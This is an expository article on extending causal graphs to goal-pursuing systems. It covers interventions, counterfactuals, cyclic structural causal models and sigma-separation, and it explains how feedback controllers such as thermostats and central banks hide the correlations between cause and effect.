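# Causal graphs for systems that pursue goals: feedback, decisions and self-prediction

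## What does an ordinary causal graph assume?

A causal graph is a diagram of what influences what. Each node stands for a variable, which is anything that can take different values (the weather, the dose of a drug, the price of bread), and an arrow from one node to another means that the first directly influences the second. The biologist Sewall Wright drew early versions in the 1920s. Such a diagram could show how a litter of guinea pigs would probably look if their environment changed. Economists, computer scientists, epidemiologists and philosophers have since developed a general theory of these models. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), a causal model predicts which variables will be correlated in data, what effects an intervention would have, and what would have happened if things had gone differently.

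Most textbook examples of causal graphs describe things without goals, such as a drug, a gas grill or a circuit of logic gates. Thermostats, households and governments are harder to draw because they act to bring something about, and many of them change what they do when the results of their actions change. Researchers have extended causal graphs to cover such systems by adding loops, nodes for choices, and nodes for the rules behind those choices. All of these extensions start from the ordinary graph, and one small example is enough to define it.

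### A house with a heater

Compagno and Zennaro (2026), in *Teleological Inference in Structural Causal Models via Intentional Interventions*, draw a house with three variables: weather → room temperature ← heater. Let W be 1 in mild weather and 0 in cold, H be 1 when the heater is on, and T be 1 when the room is warm. The equations are

W = U_W
H = U_H
T = max(W, H)

so the room is warm if the weather is mild or the heater is on. (Compagno and Zennaro add W and H together, with a trace of random noise. Taking the larger of the two keeps every value at 0 or 1.) U_W and U_H are background factors, meaning whatever settles the weather and the heater from outside the graph. Suppose each is a fair coin and neither has any bearing on the other, as if the heater ran on a timer that somebody had programmed at random.

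A structural causal model consists of a graph, an equation for each variable and probabilities for the background factors. The right-hand side of a variable's equation is its mechanism, and the graph variables that appear there are its parents. A variable's descendants are all the variables that can be reached from it by following arrows forwards. The graph holds less information than the equations. If the room were warm only when the weather was mild and the heater was on, the arrows would be the same. Whether an influence is "direct" also depends on which variables the model includes. If the radiator's temperature is added, the single arrow from heater to room becomes two arrows with the radiator in between.

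### Setting a variable

An intervention sets a variable from outside. To represent do(H = 1), we replace the equation H = U_H with H = 1 and leave the other equations unchanged. In the graph, any arrows into the heater disappear. The effects travel only forwards along the arrows, so switching on the heater may warm the room but will not change the weather. Setting do(T = 0), perhaps with a powerful air conditioner, cools the room and leaves the heater running.

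This means the equals sign in these equations works in only one direction. The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2009), in *The Art and Science of Cause and Effect*, gives the example of a circuit in which one part doubles its input, Y = 2X, and the next adds one, Z = Y + 1. To set Y to 0, we delete the first equation, and the second then gives Z = 1. But the same two equations can be rewritten in algebraically equivalent forms, some of which have no identifiable equation for Y, so we couldn't tell which one to delete. The procedure works because each equation describes a separate component, which an engineer could replace without disturbing the rest. Early economists called this property autonomy. *Causal Inference* (2025), a review of rival approaches, also notes that structural models emphasise the invariance of mechanisms under intervention.

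According to *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), a causal model needs to specify, for each variable, how to intervene on it and how to measure it. The notation do(T = 0) leaves out the method, so it has no definite meaning until someone has said how to cool the room without changing the heater or the weather. In a randomised drug trial, the method is a coin toss that decides who takes the drug, so income and health insurance, which normally influence who takes it, no longer do.

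A soft intervention replaces a variable's equation with another equation instead of a fixed value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of researchers who pay parolees a regular sum to find out whether a higher income makes them less likely to reoffend. The payments change the parolees' income, but jobs, savings and relatives still influence it as before. Definitions vary in how much the new equation may differ from the old one. Compagno and Zennaro count a change of mechanism as well behaved if it adds no inputs, while *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) lets an intervention give a variable new parents.

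### Seeing the heater off and switching it off

In the next example, an outdoor sensor replaces the timer. The sensor turns the heater on in cold weather and off in mild weather, but on one day in ten, at random, it misfires and does the opposite. This is the more permissive kind of soft intervention because it adds an arrow from weather to heater. The house behaves as follows across a hundred typical days.

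| Weather | Heater | Room | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| cold | on | warm | 45 |
| cold | off | cold | 5 |
| mild | on | warm | 5 |
| mild | off | warm | 45 |

A visitor who sees that the heater is off can be fairly confident that the room is warm. The heater is off on 50 days, and the weather is mild on 45 of them, so P(T = 1 | H = 0) = 0.9. If someone instead switches the heater off every day, its being off is no longer evidence of mild weather, because the weather no longer controls the heater. Half the days are still cold, so P(T = 1 | do(H = 0)) = 0.5.

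With the heater on, the room is always warm, whether we observe the heater or set it. Simply comparing recorded days with the heater on and off would therefore put its effect at 10 percentage points (100 per cent against 90), when the true effect is 50. We can still get the right answer from the records if they include the weather. With the heater off, the room is warm on none of the cold days and all of the mild ones. The two kinds of day are equally common, so the average is 50 per cent. This is the simplest use of the back-door criterion, a test for which variables to hold fixed before treating an observed difference as the effect of an intervention.

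Suppose the heater is on today and the room is warm. Whether the room would have been warm with the heater off is a counterfactual question, and answering it takes three steps. First, we use what actually happened to revise the probabilities of the background factors. Since the heater is on, the weather is probably cold (45 days out of 50). Second, we replace the heater's equation with H = 0. Third, we calculate the room temperature from the revised probabilities and the altered equations. The room would have been warm only if today is one of the 5 mild days, so the probability is 0.1. The same model therefore gives three probabilities of a warm room with the heater off: 0.9 if we see that it is off, 0.5 if we switch it off, and 0.1 if we imagine it off on a day when it was in fact on.

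Counterfactuals also need more information than interventions do. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 11 per cent of people exposed to asbestos develop lung cancer, against 6 per cent of people not exposed. Ted was exposed and has lung cancer. Even if exposure is independent of everything else that affects the disease, so that the two rates correctly measure the effect of exposure, they are not enough to determine whether Ted would have stayed healthy without it. The probability that he would have could be anywhere between 0.45 and 1, depending on the equation that relates exposure to the disease.

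### From arrows to correlations

Causal graphs are testable because a graph restricts which correlations can turn up in data. The restriction is the Markov condition: given the values of its parents, a variable is independent of everything that is not its descendant. Pearl and Thomas Verma proved in 1991 that the condition holds whenever the graph has no loops and the background factors are independent of one another. An equivalent statement is that the joint probability splits into one factor for each variable. For the house with the sensor,

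P(W, H, T) = P(W) × P(H | W) × P(T | W, H).

Setting the heater removes the middle factor and leaves the other two unchanged, so we can calculate the effect of an intervention from the graph and its probabilities without knowing the full equations.

In a larger graph, we can find which variables should be independent by looking at the paths between them. A path is a chain of arrows that joins two variables, whichever way the arrows point. A variable on the path is a collider if the arrows on both sides point into it, as they do into room temperature in weather → room temperature ← heater. Let Z be the set of variables whose values we know. Z blocks a path if the path contains a non-collider that is in Z, or a collider that is not in Z and has no descendants in Z. If Z blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them, and by the Markov condition they are independent given Z.

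Conditioning on a collider can make its independent causes dependent. In the house with the timer, the weather and the heater are independent, and both affect whether the room is warm. Among days when the room is warm, the heater is on in two thirds of them, but if the weather is cold it must be on, because nothing else could have warmed the room. Conditioning on a non-collider can instead remove a dependence. Cold weather both ices the pavement and triggers the sensor that turns on the heater, so icy pavements and running heaters go together. Once we know the weather, knowing whether the pavement is icy doesn't help us predict whether the heater is on.

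Compagno and Zennaro's example includes four records from the house, which do not fit the timer graph. The room is warm in all four, and the heater is on in the three with bad weather and off in the other. Four records prove little, but if the pattern persisted, we would have to conclude that either the graph lacks a connection or somebody in the house is using the heater to control the temperature.

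The Markov condition lets us infer missing correlations from missing arrows. Faithfulness lets us infer in the other direction, by assuming that variables are independent only where the structure of the graph implies it. This assumption can fail when effects cancel. The philosopher Naftali Weinberger (2023), in *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference*, gives the example of someone who exercises to burn calories but gets hungry and eats more as a result. Let α be the direct effect of exercise on the calorie balance, β its effect on eating, and γ the effect of eating on the balance. If α = −βγ, the two effects cancel exactly, and exercise is uncorrelated with the calorie balance despite affecting it along both routes.

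The usual defence is that such a coincidence would be extraordinary. The values of α, β and γ that cancel exactly form a set of measure zero, which means they take up no volume in the space of possible values. The notebook page *Graphical Causal Models* compares a failure of faithfulness to an elaborate conspiracy among the probabilities that almost any change to them would break up. Weinberger replies that measure zero implies improbable only with a further assumption about how the values arise, whether naturally or by design. It seems safest to follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy and treat faithfulness as a working rule for choosing between graphs, not as a truth about causation.

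### Four assumptions

A heater controlled by a timer or an outdoor sensor satisfies everything above. A system that pursues an outcome can break any of four assumptions.

1. There are no loops, so the background factors settle every value in one pass along the arrows. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) lists this among the limitations of structural causal models, and a heater that responds to the same room temperature it changes is enough to violate it.
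2. Causes leave correlations, which is faithfulness in other words. A thermostat that does its job keeps the room steady in all weathers and so, as Weinberger points out, breaks faithfulness by design.
3. Each mechanism can change without the others changing. New insulation alters only the rule for room temperature, yet a household that hears of it in advance may also run the heater differently, a possibility that *Discovering Agents* (2022) allows for by separating interventions that agents know about beforehand from those they do not.
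4. Whoever intervenes stands outside the graph. A tenant who turns up the heater because the room feels cold is intervening on the house and is also part of how the house works.

The third assumption matters even if you only want to predict the effect of a single change. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) observes that cutting the arrows into a node represents the idea that effects travel only downstream. The heater is upstream of the room. If the household runs the heater differently because it learns about the insulation, then a change to the room's mechanism has affected something upstream, and the ordinary graph has no arrow for that effect.

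### The sceptical view

One may doubt that any of this needs a new kind of graph. A tenant, a thermostat or a firm is a physical mechanism, and its choices have causes like anything else. A modeller can add any missing causes to the graph.

On this view, the loop comes from leaving out time. The temperature at noon influences what the tenant intends to do, the intention sets the heater, and the heater changes the temperature at one o'clock. The temperatures at noon and one o'clock are separate nodes, so the arrows don't form a loop. Compagno and Zennaro draw a similar graph as an existing alternative to their own proposal. Weinberger also models self-regulating devices with equations that follow them through time, and argues that failures of faithfulness are harmless as long as each model describes the system at its own time scale. The graph can also include news of the insulation as a variable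 with an arrow to the tenant's behaviour, which makes the adaptation an ordinary downstream effect.

The mathematics gives the sceptic some support. *The Reasons that Agents Act* uses models with a special node for an agent's decision. Adding a policy, which is a rule for what the agent does given what it observes, turns such a model into an ordinary structural causal model. Once the modeller has specified what the tenant would do in every situation, an equation can represent the tenant's decision, just as equations represent the other variables.

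Compagno and Zennaro have two main objections to the dated graph. It needs extra variables and measurements at several moments, when an investigator may have only undated records. It also treats one fixed way of acting as part of the house, so the modeller can no longer compare the house left to itself with the same house under different tenants. These are good reasons to want an alternative, but they do not show that the ordinary graph must fail.

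Pearl raises a deeper difficulty. Interventions come from outside a model, so the more the model includes, the less remains outside to intervene. Pearl uses a drawing by Descartes of a hand, an eye and a ray of light. If we study only the object, the hand's movement changes the angle of the ray; if we study only the brain, the ray causes the hand to move. If the model includes the entire universe, "causality disappears because interventions disappear". The sceptic needs only a graph that includes the house and the tenant but leaves out the experimenter. The example of a house with one heater can't settle whether every system that pursues an outcome has such a graph, in which the other mechanisms stay the same when the experimenter changes one.

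## What does a loop in a causal graph mean?

A tenant who runs the heater according to the room temperature creates a loop in the graph: room temperature → heater → room temperature. Such loops are read in two ways. One is the sceptic's, that the loop is shorthand for a longer graph in which each node is a variable at a particular time. In the other, each arrow belongs to an equation, and all the equations must hold at the same time once the system has stopped changing. The two readings often give the same answer, but a model with two variables can show when they differ.

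### Two shops

Suppose two neighbouring shops set their prices by fixed rules. Each charges a basic amount plus some multiple of what the other charges:

X = aY + U
Y = bX + V

X and Y are the prices, U and V the basic amounts, and a and b the strengths of the two influences. Substituting the second equation into the first gives X = abX + aV + U. So, as long as ab is not 1,

X = (U + aV)/(1 − ab)
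Y = (V + bU)/(1 − ab).

With a = b = 0.5 and U = V = 1, each shop charges 1 plus half of the other's price, and both prices are 2. Interventions work as they do in graphs without loops. If the first shop gives its goods away, we write this as do(X = 0), delete the equation for X and keep the equation for Y, which gives Y = 1.

The loop unrolls if each shop sets its price in response to what the other charged the day before. The graph then contains chains such as X1 → Y2 → X3, and no path returns to its start. If both prices begin at 0, they go to 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, and the gap to 2 halves every day. The intervention do(X = 0) in the equilibrium model corresponds to holding X at 0 every day. If the first shop charges 0 for only one day, the second charges 1 the day after, and then both prices move back toward 2.

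A loop also makes the observed relation between X and Y differ from the effect of X on Y, because the data also reflect the influence of Y on X. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026), a review, notes that fixing X at x leaves Y = bx plus noise, so the effect of X on Y is b. But if U and V vary independently and with equal variance across pairs of shops, the slope of the line that best predicts Y from X is (a + b)/(1 + a²). When a = b = 0.5, the slope is 0.8, although the effect is only 0.5. When a = 1 and b = −0.5, the slope is +0.25, so even the sign is wrong. Desai, Parimi and Singh (2026), in *Feedback, condensation and induced confounding*, warn of this problem in engineered systems and recommend using an instrument, something that disturbs X without directly affecting Y. The first shop's rent might be one. A change in rent that raises U by 1 raises X by 1/(1 − ab)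 and Y by b/(1 − ab), so dividing the change in Y by the change in X gives b.

### Solutions that the process never reaches

The table follows the day-by-day process for four pairs of strengths, always with U = V = 1 and both variables starting at 0. (It is best to think of X and Y as plain numbers here, since some of them fall below zero.)

| a | b | X on days 1 to 5 | X that solves the equations |
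|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875, 1.9375 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | none |
| 2 | 1 | 1, 3, 5, 9, 13 | −3 |
| −2 | 1 | 1, −1, −3, 1, 5 | −1/3 |

When a = b = 1, each shop must charge 1 more than the other, so no pair of prices satisfies both rules. If V were −1 instead, the two rules would be equivalent, and any prices with X one above Y would satisfy them. In general, when ab = 1, there are infinitely many solutions if U + aV = 0 and none otherwise.

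The case a = 2, b = 1 is more misleading because the equations have exactly one solution, X = −3 and Y = −2. The process never reaches it unless it starts exactly there, because any distance from it doubles every two days. The solution comes from dividing by 1 − ab, which is a quick way of adding up 1 + ab + (ab)² + …, where each further term is one more trip round the loop. The sum is finite only if ab lies between −1 and 1, but the division gives a number even when ab = 2. Raising U from 1 to 2, for example, lowers the solution for X from −3 to −4, but makes the actual process climb faster.

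Desai and colleagues separate the two conditions for linear systems of any size. Let A be the matrix of influences from one step to the next. The equilibrium is unique if I − A has an inverse, where I is the identity matrix. The system settles there if the spectral radius of A, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is below 1. For the shops, these conditions are ab ≠ 1 and |ab| < 1. The second condition implies the first, but a system with a unique equilibrium may not settle there.

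Whether a loop settles depends on how its variables change over time. The equilibrium equations leave this out, so a cyclic model alone isn't enough to check stability. With a = −2 and b = 1, X swings ever more widely if each variable jumps straight to the value its rule prescribes. If each variable instead moves a tenth of the way to that value each day, the system settles at X = −1/3 and Y = 2/3.

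### Interventions that create or destroy solutions

The general theory also covers nonlinear equations and hidden common causes. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (Bongers, Forré and colleagues, 2021) is its published form, and *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models* (Bongers, Peters and colleagues, 2016) is an earlier version. Both treat a model's solutions as separate from the model, so an intervention always produces a well-defined model, even if that model has no solution. A solution is a set of random variables that satisfies every equation with probability one. It is a fixed point of the equations, much as a forecast can be a fixed point if it stays correct after it is announced.

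The central concept is unique solvability. A model is uniquely solvable with respect to a group of variables if the group's own equations have exactly one solution, whatever the values of the other variables and for almost all values of the background factors. This holds for every group in a model without loops, so textbooks seldom mention it. A model with loops may be uniquely solvable with respect to all its variables together but not with respect to some smaller group, and intervening on the variables outside that group can then leave the model with no solution or more than one.

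Take again the shops that each insist on charging 1 more than the other. Together they have no solution, but do(X = 0) creates one, with Y = 1. Now suppose the council orders the second shop to take off a discount Z, equal to the first shop's price:

X = Y + 1
Y = X − Z + 1
Z = X

The only solution is X = 2, Y = 1, Z = 2. If the council fixes the discount at 0, the shops are back in their original contest and no pair of prices satisfies the equations. If it fixes the discount at 2, the value it already had, the first two equations become the same and infinitely many pairs of prices satisfy them. If the shops adjust gradually, their final prices depend on their starting prices, and an ordinary structural causal model cannot represent that dependence. Bongers and colleagues point to a wider class, causal constraints models, which can describe equilibria that depend on the starting state. However,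 these models have no single graph that shows both the independences and the effects of interventions.

Forré and Mooij (2018), in *Constraint-based Causal Discovery for Non-Linear Structural Causal Models*, compare the problem to gears. A ring with an odd number of gears cannot turn, even if every neighbouring pair meshes properly.

Bongers and colleagues call a model simple if it is uniquely solvable with respect to every group of its variables. The model with the discount is not simple, because X and Y fail as a pair once Z is fixed. Simple models keep most of what makes acyclic ones convenient:

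- The probabilities under observation, intervention and counterfactual supposition all exist and are unique.
- Setting any variables to any values gives another simple model.
- A modeller can solve for some variables and drop them from the graph without changing any conclusion about the rest.
- If setting one variable changes another, a path of arrows leads from the first to the second.

The last of these can fail, even though it sounds obvious. Bongers and colleagues construct a model in which the equation for X3 is X3 = X3, which puts no constraint on its value. The equation for X4 is X4 = X3, and the equation for X2 can hold only if X3 equals X1. Setting X1 therefore changes X4, although no path of arrows runs from X1 to X4.

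Simplicity is a property of the equations and does not guarantee that the process settles. With a = 2 and b = 1, the shops' model is simple, but their prices diverge.

### Which independences survive in a loop

In a graph without loops, d-separation tells us which variables must be independent. It still works for some loops. According to Bongers and colleagues, it holds in a uniquely solvable linear model if every equation includes some background factor and these factors have continuous distributions. It also holds for discrete variables under an extra solvability condition. (Pearl and Rina Dechter had published the discrete result without that condition, and Radford Neal found a counterexample.) Nonlinear loops among continuous variables can break it. The standard example has four variables, with independent normal background factors E1 to E4:

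X1 = E1
X2 = E2
X3 = X1·X4 + E3
X4 = X2·X3 + E4

X3 and X4 form the loop, with X1 pointing into X3 and X2 pointing into X4. Suppose we know X3 and X4. The path X1 → X3 → X4 ← X2 is blocked because X3 is a non-collider on it, and the path X1 → X3 ← X4 ← X2 is blocked because X4 is. D-separation therefore implies that X1 and X2 are independent given X3 and X4, but they are not.

Solving the loop gives X3 = (X1·E4 + E3)/(1 − X1·X2). The product X1·X2 replaces ab from the shops example, so the strength of the feedback now varies from case to case. When the product is near 1, the loop greatly magnifies the background factors. Small values of X3 and X4 are therefore evidence that the product is not near 1, and so evidence about X1 and X2 jointly. For instance, if X3 and X4 are both 0, learning that X1 = 1 makes values of X2 near 1 very unlikely, while learning that X1 = 0 does not.

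The joint probability density contains the factor |1 − X1·X2|, which does not split into a function of X1 times a function of X2. In a linear loop the corresponding factor is the constant |1 − ab|, so this problem does not arise. *Equilibrium Causal Games* (2026), which applies cyclic models to loops among the decision rules of several agents, states that in a loop of this shape the independence holds if and only if the factor splits.

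The replacement, σ-separation (sigma-separation), changes only the rule for non-colliders. Two variables are in the same strongly connected component if arrows lead from each to the other, directly or through other variables. A non-collider whose value we know blocks a path only if one of its arrows on that path points to a variable in a different component. On the first path in the example, X3 points to X4, which is in the same component, so X3 no longer blocks the path. X4 is a known collider on that path, so it leaves the path open too. The graph therefore no longer implies the false independence. Forré and Mooij explain the rule by saying that variables in a loop depend on each other so strongly that knowing one can block a path only where the path leaves the loop. In a graph without loops, every component has one variable, so σ-separation reduces to d-separation.

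A modeller can also keep using d-separation by redrawing the graph. They delete the arrows inside each loop, draw an arrow to every variable in the loop from anything outside that influenced any of them, and give the loop's variables a hidden common cause. *Data-Driven and Cycle-Agnostic Covariate Selection for Nonparametric Causal Effect Estimation* (2026) uses this equivalence to choose which variables to hold fixed when estimating an effect, without first finding out whether the system has loops. *Stable Blanket with Hidden Variables and Cycles* (2026) shows that a variable on the far side of a loop can still help to predict one on the near side, which is easier to see in the redrawn graph because the two are neighbours there.

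σ-separation is safer than d-separation and less informative. Every independence that it implies follows from d-separation as well, but not the other way round, so a cyclic graph gives an investigator fewer predictions to test. Discovery methods also have to assume faithfulness, in a version for loops called σ-faithfulness. For two common families of acyclic models, mathematicians have proved that the ordinary version fails only for a set of parameter values of measure zero. Bongers and colleagues knew of no such proof for loops.

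Under that assumption, Mooij and Claassen showed in *Constraint-Based Causal Discovery using Partial Ancestral Graphs in the presence of Cycles* (2020) that Fast Causal Inference, a well-known algorithm for acyclic graphs, is also sound for simple cyclic models. The algorithm cannot always recover the loop, because different feedback structures can imply the same independences. *σ-Maximal Ancestral Graphs* (2025) and *Interpretable Causal Graphical Models for Equilibrium Systems with Confounding* (Teh, Sadeghi and Soo, 2026) develop graphs for systems with hidden variables. *SCOUT* (2026) learns cyclic graphs from experiments with soft interventions, even when the variables they changed are unknown.

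### Equations taken from a process

The equations in a loop often come from a description of how things change. For example, two masses might sit on a line between walls at positions 0 and 3, with identical springs connecting each wall to the nearest mass and the masses to each other. Each mass has a differential equation that relates its acceleration to the pull of its neighbours and to friction, which eventually brings it to rest. Setting every velocity and acceleration to zero and solving each mass's equation for that mass's position gives the equilibrium model, Q1 = Q2/2 and Q2 = (Q1 + 3)/2. This is the shops' model again, with a = b = 0.5, and the masses rest at 1 and 2. Holding the first mass against its wall, do(Q1 = 0), moves the second to 1.5.

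Joris Mooij, Dominik Janzing and Bernhard Schölkopf showed in 2013 how to derive causal models from differential equations in this way. The example is a smaller version of one in Bongers and colleagues. Each equation remains assigned to the variable whose motion it governs, so we know which equation to delete when someone holds a mass in place.

Matching equations to variables is harder when a variable drops out of its own equation. Suppose a harbour lands 4 tonnes of fish a day, buyers want D = 10 − P tonnes at price P, and the price rises at a rate equal to demand minus supply. At equilibrium the price equation becomes D = 4, which doesn't contain the price. Thomas Richardson and James Robins argued that a structural causal model cannot represent such a market. Bongers and colleagues reply that it can if a variable may be its own parent, as in P = P + D − 4, which together with the demand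 equation gives P = 6 and D = 4.

Herbert Simon introduced an older method, which first solves the equations that can be solved on their own, then draws arrows to the variables that depend on the results. Yumi Iwasaki and Simon later used it to simplify models in which some parts reach equilibrium much faster than others. In the fish market, D = 4 has only one unknown, so it determines demand, which then determines the price. The resulting graph is supply → demand → price, with no loop.

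If the government now caps the price at 3, we delete the price equation, P = 10 − D, from Simon's graph, and demand stays at 4. In the original process, we replace the rule for price changes and keep the buyers' rule, so demand rises to 7 and there is a lasting shortage of 3 tonnes. The second answer is right. Dash (2005), in *Restructuring Dynamic Causal Systems in Equilibrium*, addresses the general problem that intervening and then letting the system settle can give a different result from letting it settle and then intervening on the equilibrium model. Dash took this as a reason to distrust causal models learned from equilibrium data.

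Weinberger (2021), in *Intervening and Letting Go*, disagrees. There are two incompatible models, one for when somebody fixes the variable and one for when it is free to move, and Weinberger sees no basis for preferring the first. The fish market partly supports this. If buyers become keener, so that D = 12 − P, an uncapped price rises to 8 and demand stays at 4, as Simon's graph implies. Under the cap, demand rises to 9, so each graph is correct for its own situation. But Dash's worry remains for anyone who has only records of markets at rest. Those records satisfy the same equations whichever graph we draw, so we cannot use them to predict what a price cap would do.

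### What unrolling costs

The dated graph avoids most of these difficulties. Each day's values follow from the previous day's, so there is always exactly one solution, and a price cap is just a value set on a run of days. However, the dated graph needs more variables and data. Two shops over thirty days need sixty nodes instead of two, along with starting values and, if conditions change daily, sixty background factors. An intervention must specify dates as well as a value. An equilibrium model needs only one undated record of each pair of shops, provided that U and V stayed constant long enough for the prices to settle and that the prices have done so.

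Measurements also have to be as frequent as the reactions in the loop. Suppose the shops react daily, each with fresh, independent noise, but the investigator records prices only every second day. The first shop's price on day 3 depends on the second shop's price on day 2, which depends on the first shop's price on day 1. The second shop's prices on days 1 and 3 belong to a separate chain. If the two chains start out independent, the two shops' recorded prices will be unrelated, even though each shop sets its price by watching the other.

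*Towards Realistic Models of Change* (Beretta, 2026) treats cyclic models as compressed versions of processes in time and gives a general method for compressing such processes. The method starts from vector autoregressions, in which each variable is a weighted sum of recent values plus noise, and produces an equilibrium model that preserves the effects of interventions. It assumes the process is stable, which for the shops again means |ab| < 1.

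Even a valid compression discards the fluctuations around the equilibrium. If each day brings fresh noise of variance 1 to both shops' prices, the variance of X is (1 + a²)/(1 − a²b²). With b = 1, changing a from −0.5 to −0.99 raises this variance from about 1.7 to about 100. The 1 − ab in the equilibrium formula only rises from 1.5 to 1.99, so the settled model doesn't show that the prices now swing much more widely. Desai and colleagues propose a compromise for systems with fast and slow parts, such as a power converter's quick control loops and the slower layer that supervises them. They replace the fast loop with its equilibrium and add a connection, of calculable strength, between the outputs that the loop makes fluctuate together. This works only if the loop is stable and settles much faster than the slower layer acts.

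## Why do control systems hide cause and effect?

A thermostat forms a loop with the room it heats, and it keeps one variable in that loop steady while the weather changes. Engineers call such a device a feedback controller. Kennaway (2013), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, describes any feedback controller with four signals:

- The perception P is the quantity that the controller measures and holds steady, here the room temperature.
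- The reference R is the value at which the controller holds it, here the setting on the dial.
- The output O is what the controller does, here the heat it supplies.
- The disturbance D is everything else that affects P, such as the weather, an open window or a room full of guests.

The arrows are R → O, P → O, O → P and D → P. No arrow runs from D to O, because a thermostat measures only the temperature and has no information about what changed it. A controller also draws on a source of energy to do its work, so Kennaway doesn't count a nail as one, although a nail holds things still too. (Whether a thermostat is an agent is a separate question.)

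### A controller in two equations

Kennaway's first example is

dO/dt = k(R − P)
P = O + D

The output rises while the perception is below the reference and falls while it is above. The gain k sets how fast the output changes. We can think of all four signals as degrees above or below some baseline, with a heater that can also cool.

Substituting the second equation into the first gives dO/dt = k((R − D) − O). If R and D stay constant, O moves towards R − D and stops there, and P then equals R. When cold weather takes 3 degrees from the room, the output ends up 3 degrees higher and the room returns to the dial setting. The gain affects only how long this takes. With k = 100, the remaining gap halves about every 0.007 seconds.

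Kennaway simulated this controller for 1,000 seconds with k = 100 and R fixed at 0. The disturbance varied smoothly and randomly, with a standard deviation of 1, and slowly enough for the controller to keep up.

| Signals | Direct causal link | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| O and P | in both directions | 0.002 |
| P and D | D affects P | 0.043 |
| O and D | none | −0.999 |

D and O are almost perfectly correlated, even though D affects O only through P. P is directly linked to both, but its correlation with each is close to zero.

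The −0.999 is the easiest to explain. To keep the room at 0, the heater has to supply whatever the weather takes away, so O is nearly equal to −D. P hardly moves, with a standard deviation 23.2 times smaller than D's, and its small movements are the errors that occur before the output catches up.

The near-zero correlation between O and P comes from the first equation. With R = 0, it gives P = −(1/k) dO/dt, so the perception is proportional to the rate at which the output is changing. In the long run, a quantity that wanders within limits has no correlation with its own rate of change, because it rises through any given level as often as it falls through it. (The integral of x·dx/dt is x²/2, which depends only on where x starts and ends, so its average over a long run shrinks to zero.)

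The other two correlations follow from this. Let e be the standard deviation of P divided by that of D, which is 1/23.2, or 0.043. Because D = P − O and O is uncorrelated with P, the correlation is e between P and D, and −√(1 − e²), or −0.999, between O and D. Both values match the simulation.

### Why more data do not help

Two unrelated signals of this kind can easily show a correlation of a few hundredths over 1,000 seconds, so Kennaway treats anything below about 0.05 as indistinguishable from zero. A longer run would reduce this noise but would not reveal a correlation between O and P, because the true value is zero. It would eventually confirm that the 0.043 correlation between P and D is real, so Kennaway slightly overstates the case for that pair. However, that correlation shrinks as the controller improves. Raising k to 1,000 would cut it to about 0.004, and no positive value of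 k would make O and P correlated. A more sensitive statistic than correlation wouldn't find a relationship between O and P at a given moment either. Because these signals are normally distributed and O and P are uncorrelated, knowing the value of one at that moment doesn't help predict the value of the other.

Holding the disturbance D fixed would reveal the effect of O, since P = O + D exactly, but D includes every other influence on the room, and nobody can measure them all. In another simulation, Kennaway left a tenth of the variance of D unmeasured, and the sum of O and the measured part then had a correlation of only 0.132 with P. Kennaway's figures imply that a regression of P on O and the measured disturbance would put the effect of O at about 0.02, when the true effect is 1. The estimate is so low because, once we account for the measured disturbances, most of the remaining variation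 in O is a response that cancels the unmeasured ones.

The pattern changes if somebody keeps turning the dial that sets R. When Kennaway let R vary as much as D and independently of it, P followed R almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.998. O was then close to R − D, so its correlation was about 0.72 with R and with P, and −0.72 with D. The output's effect on the room now showed up as a correlation between O and P. But O was uncorrelated with the gap R − P (−0.002), even though only that gap drives it.

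Closely spaced records do help. From one thousandth of a second to the next, the change in O is proportional to the gap, so an investigator who compares P with *changes* in O will find a nearly perfect correlation. As with the two shops, the measurements must be frequent enough to follow the loop, and the investigator also needs a reason to look at changes instead of levels. Kennaway uses a capacitor to show how easily the evidence disappears. The current is proportional to the rate of change of the voltage, but if the voltage varies at random and the readings are too far apart, the paired values of current and voltage look unrelated.

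### Cancelling paths are a different problem

In the earlier example of exercise and appetite, the correlation vanished only because two effects happened to cancel exactly. With the controller, O and P are uncorrelated for every positive k. The usual defence of faithfulness, that exact cancellation has measure zero, therefore does not apply to controllers.

Weinberger discusses a case that could involve either cancelling paths or feedback control. A city improves its roads, which encourages speeding, and hires police to offset the extra deaths. If the planners know the size of each effect and hire exactly the right number of officers, the path from roads to deaths through speeding cancels the path through policing. If they instead watch the number of deaths and hire more officers whenever it rises, they are running a feedback controller and don't need to know the size of either effect.

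Andersen argues in *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters* (2013) that even exact balance may be common in living things. The paper's analogy is rational numbers, which also have measure zero among the real numbers but come up all the time because we don't pick numbers at random. Evolution doesn't select organisms at random either. Sea slugs in estuaries keep their internal salt level steady while the water around them goes from nearly fresh to very salty, and the ones that couldn't died. Internal and external salinity are therefore independent over the range in which the animals live, despite several causal links between them.

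Tests of discovery methods have focused on the simpler problem. *TCD-Arena* (2026), a benchmark for methods that learn causal graphs from time series, violates faithfulness by tuning one path to cancel another, so a method could do well on it and still fail on data from a thermostat.

### Friedman's thermostat

Economists know this problem as Friedman's thermostat, after Milton Friedman. In *The Fed's Thermostat*, Friedman (2003) credited the US Federal Reserve with keeping prices much more stable than in its first seven decades. The economist Nick Rowe, quoted in Washington Monthly, illustrates the problem with a driver who keeps a car at a steady speed over hills. The pedal is the output, the hills are the disturbance and the speed is the perception. If the driver does this well, speed is uncorrelated with both the pedal and the hills, so someone who sees only those records might conclude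 that the pedal has no effect on speed.

A central bank that stabilises inflation can make its own instruments look useless in the same way. The blog post *monetary policy analysis is hard* (2017) quotes economists who found that measured inflation expectations did not help forecast changes in inflation. They thought this was probably a side effect of successful policy.

An expected correlation can also be missing for reasons other than a controller. Friedman and Anna Schwartz found a correlation of 0.64 between the growth of money and the growth of output in the United States, but essentially none in Britain between 1873 and 1975. Nelson (2012), in *The Correlation between Money and Output in the United Kingdom*, traces the British result mainly to a miners' strike in 1974 and interwar shifts in import and export prices. Poor early output data also contributed. After allowing for these,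 Nelson finds a positive correlation in Britain too. Finding out whether a controller is the reason for a missing correlation usually takes an intervention.

### Holding the room by force

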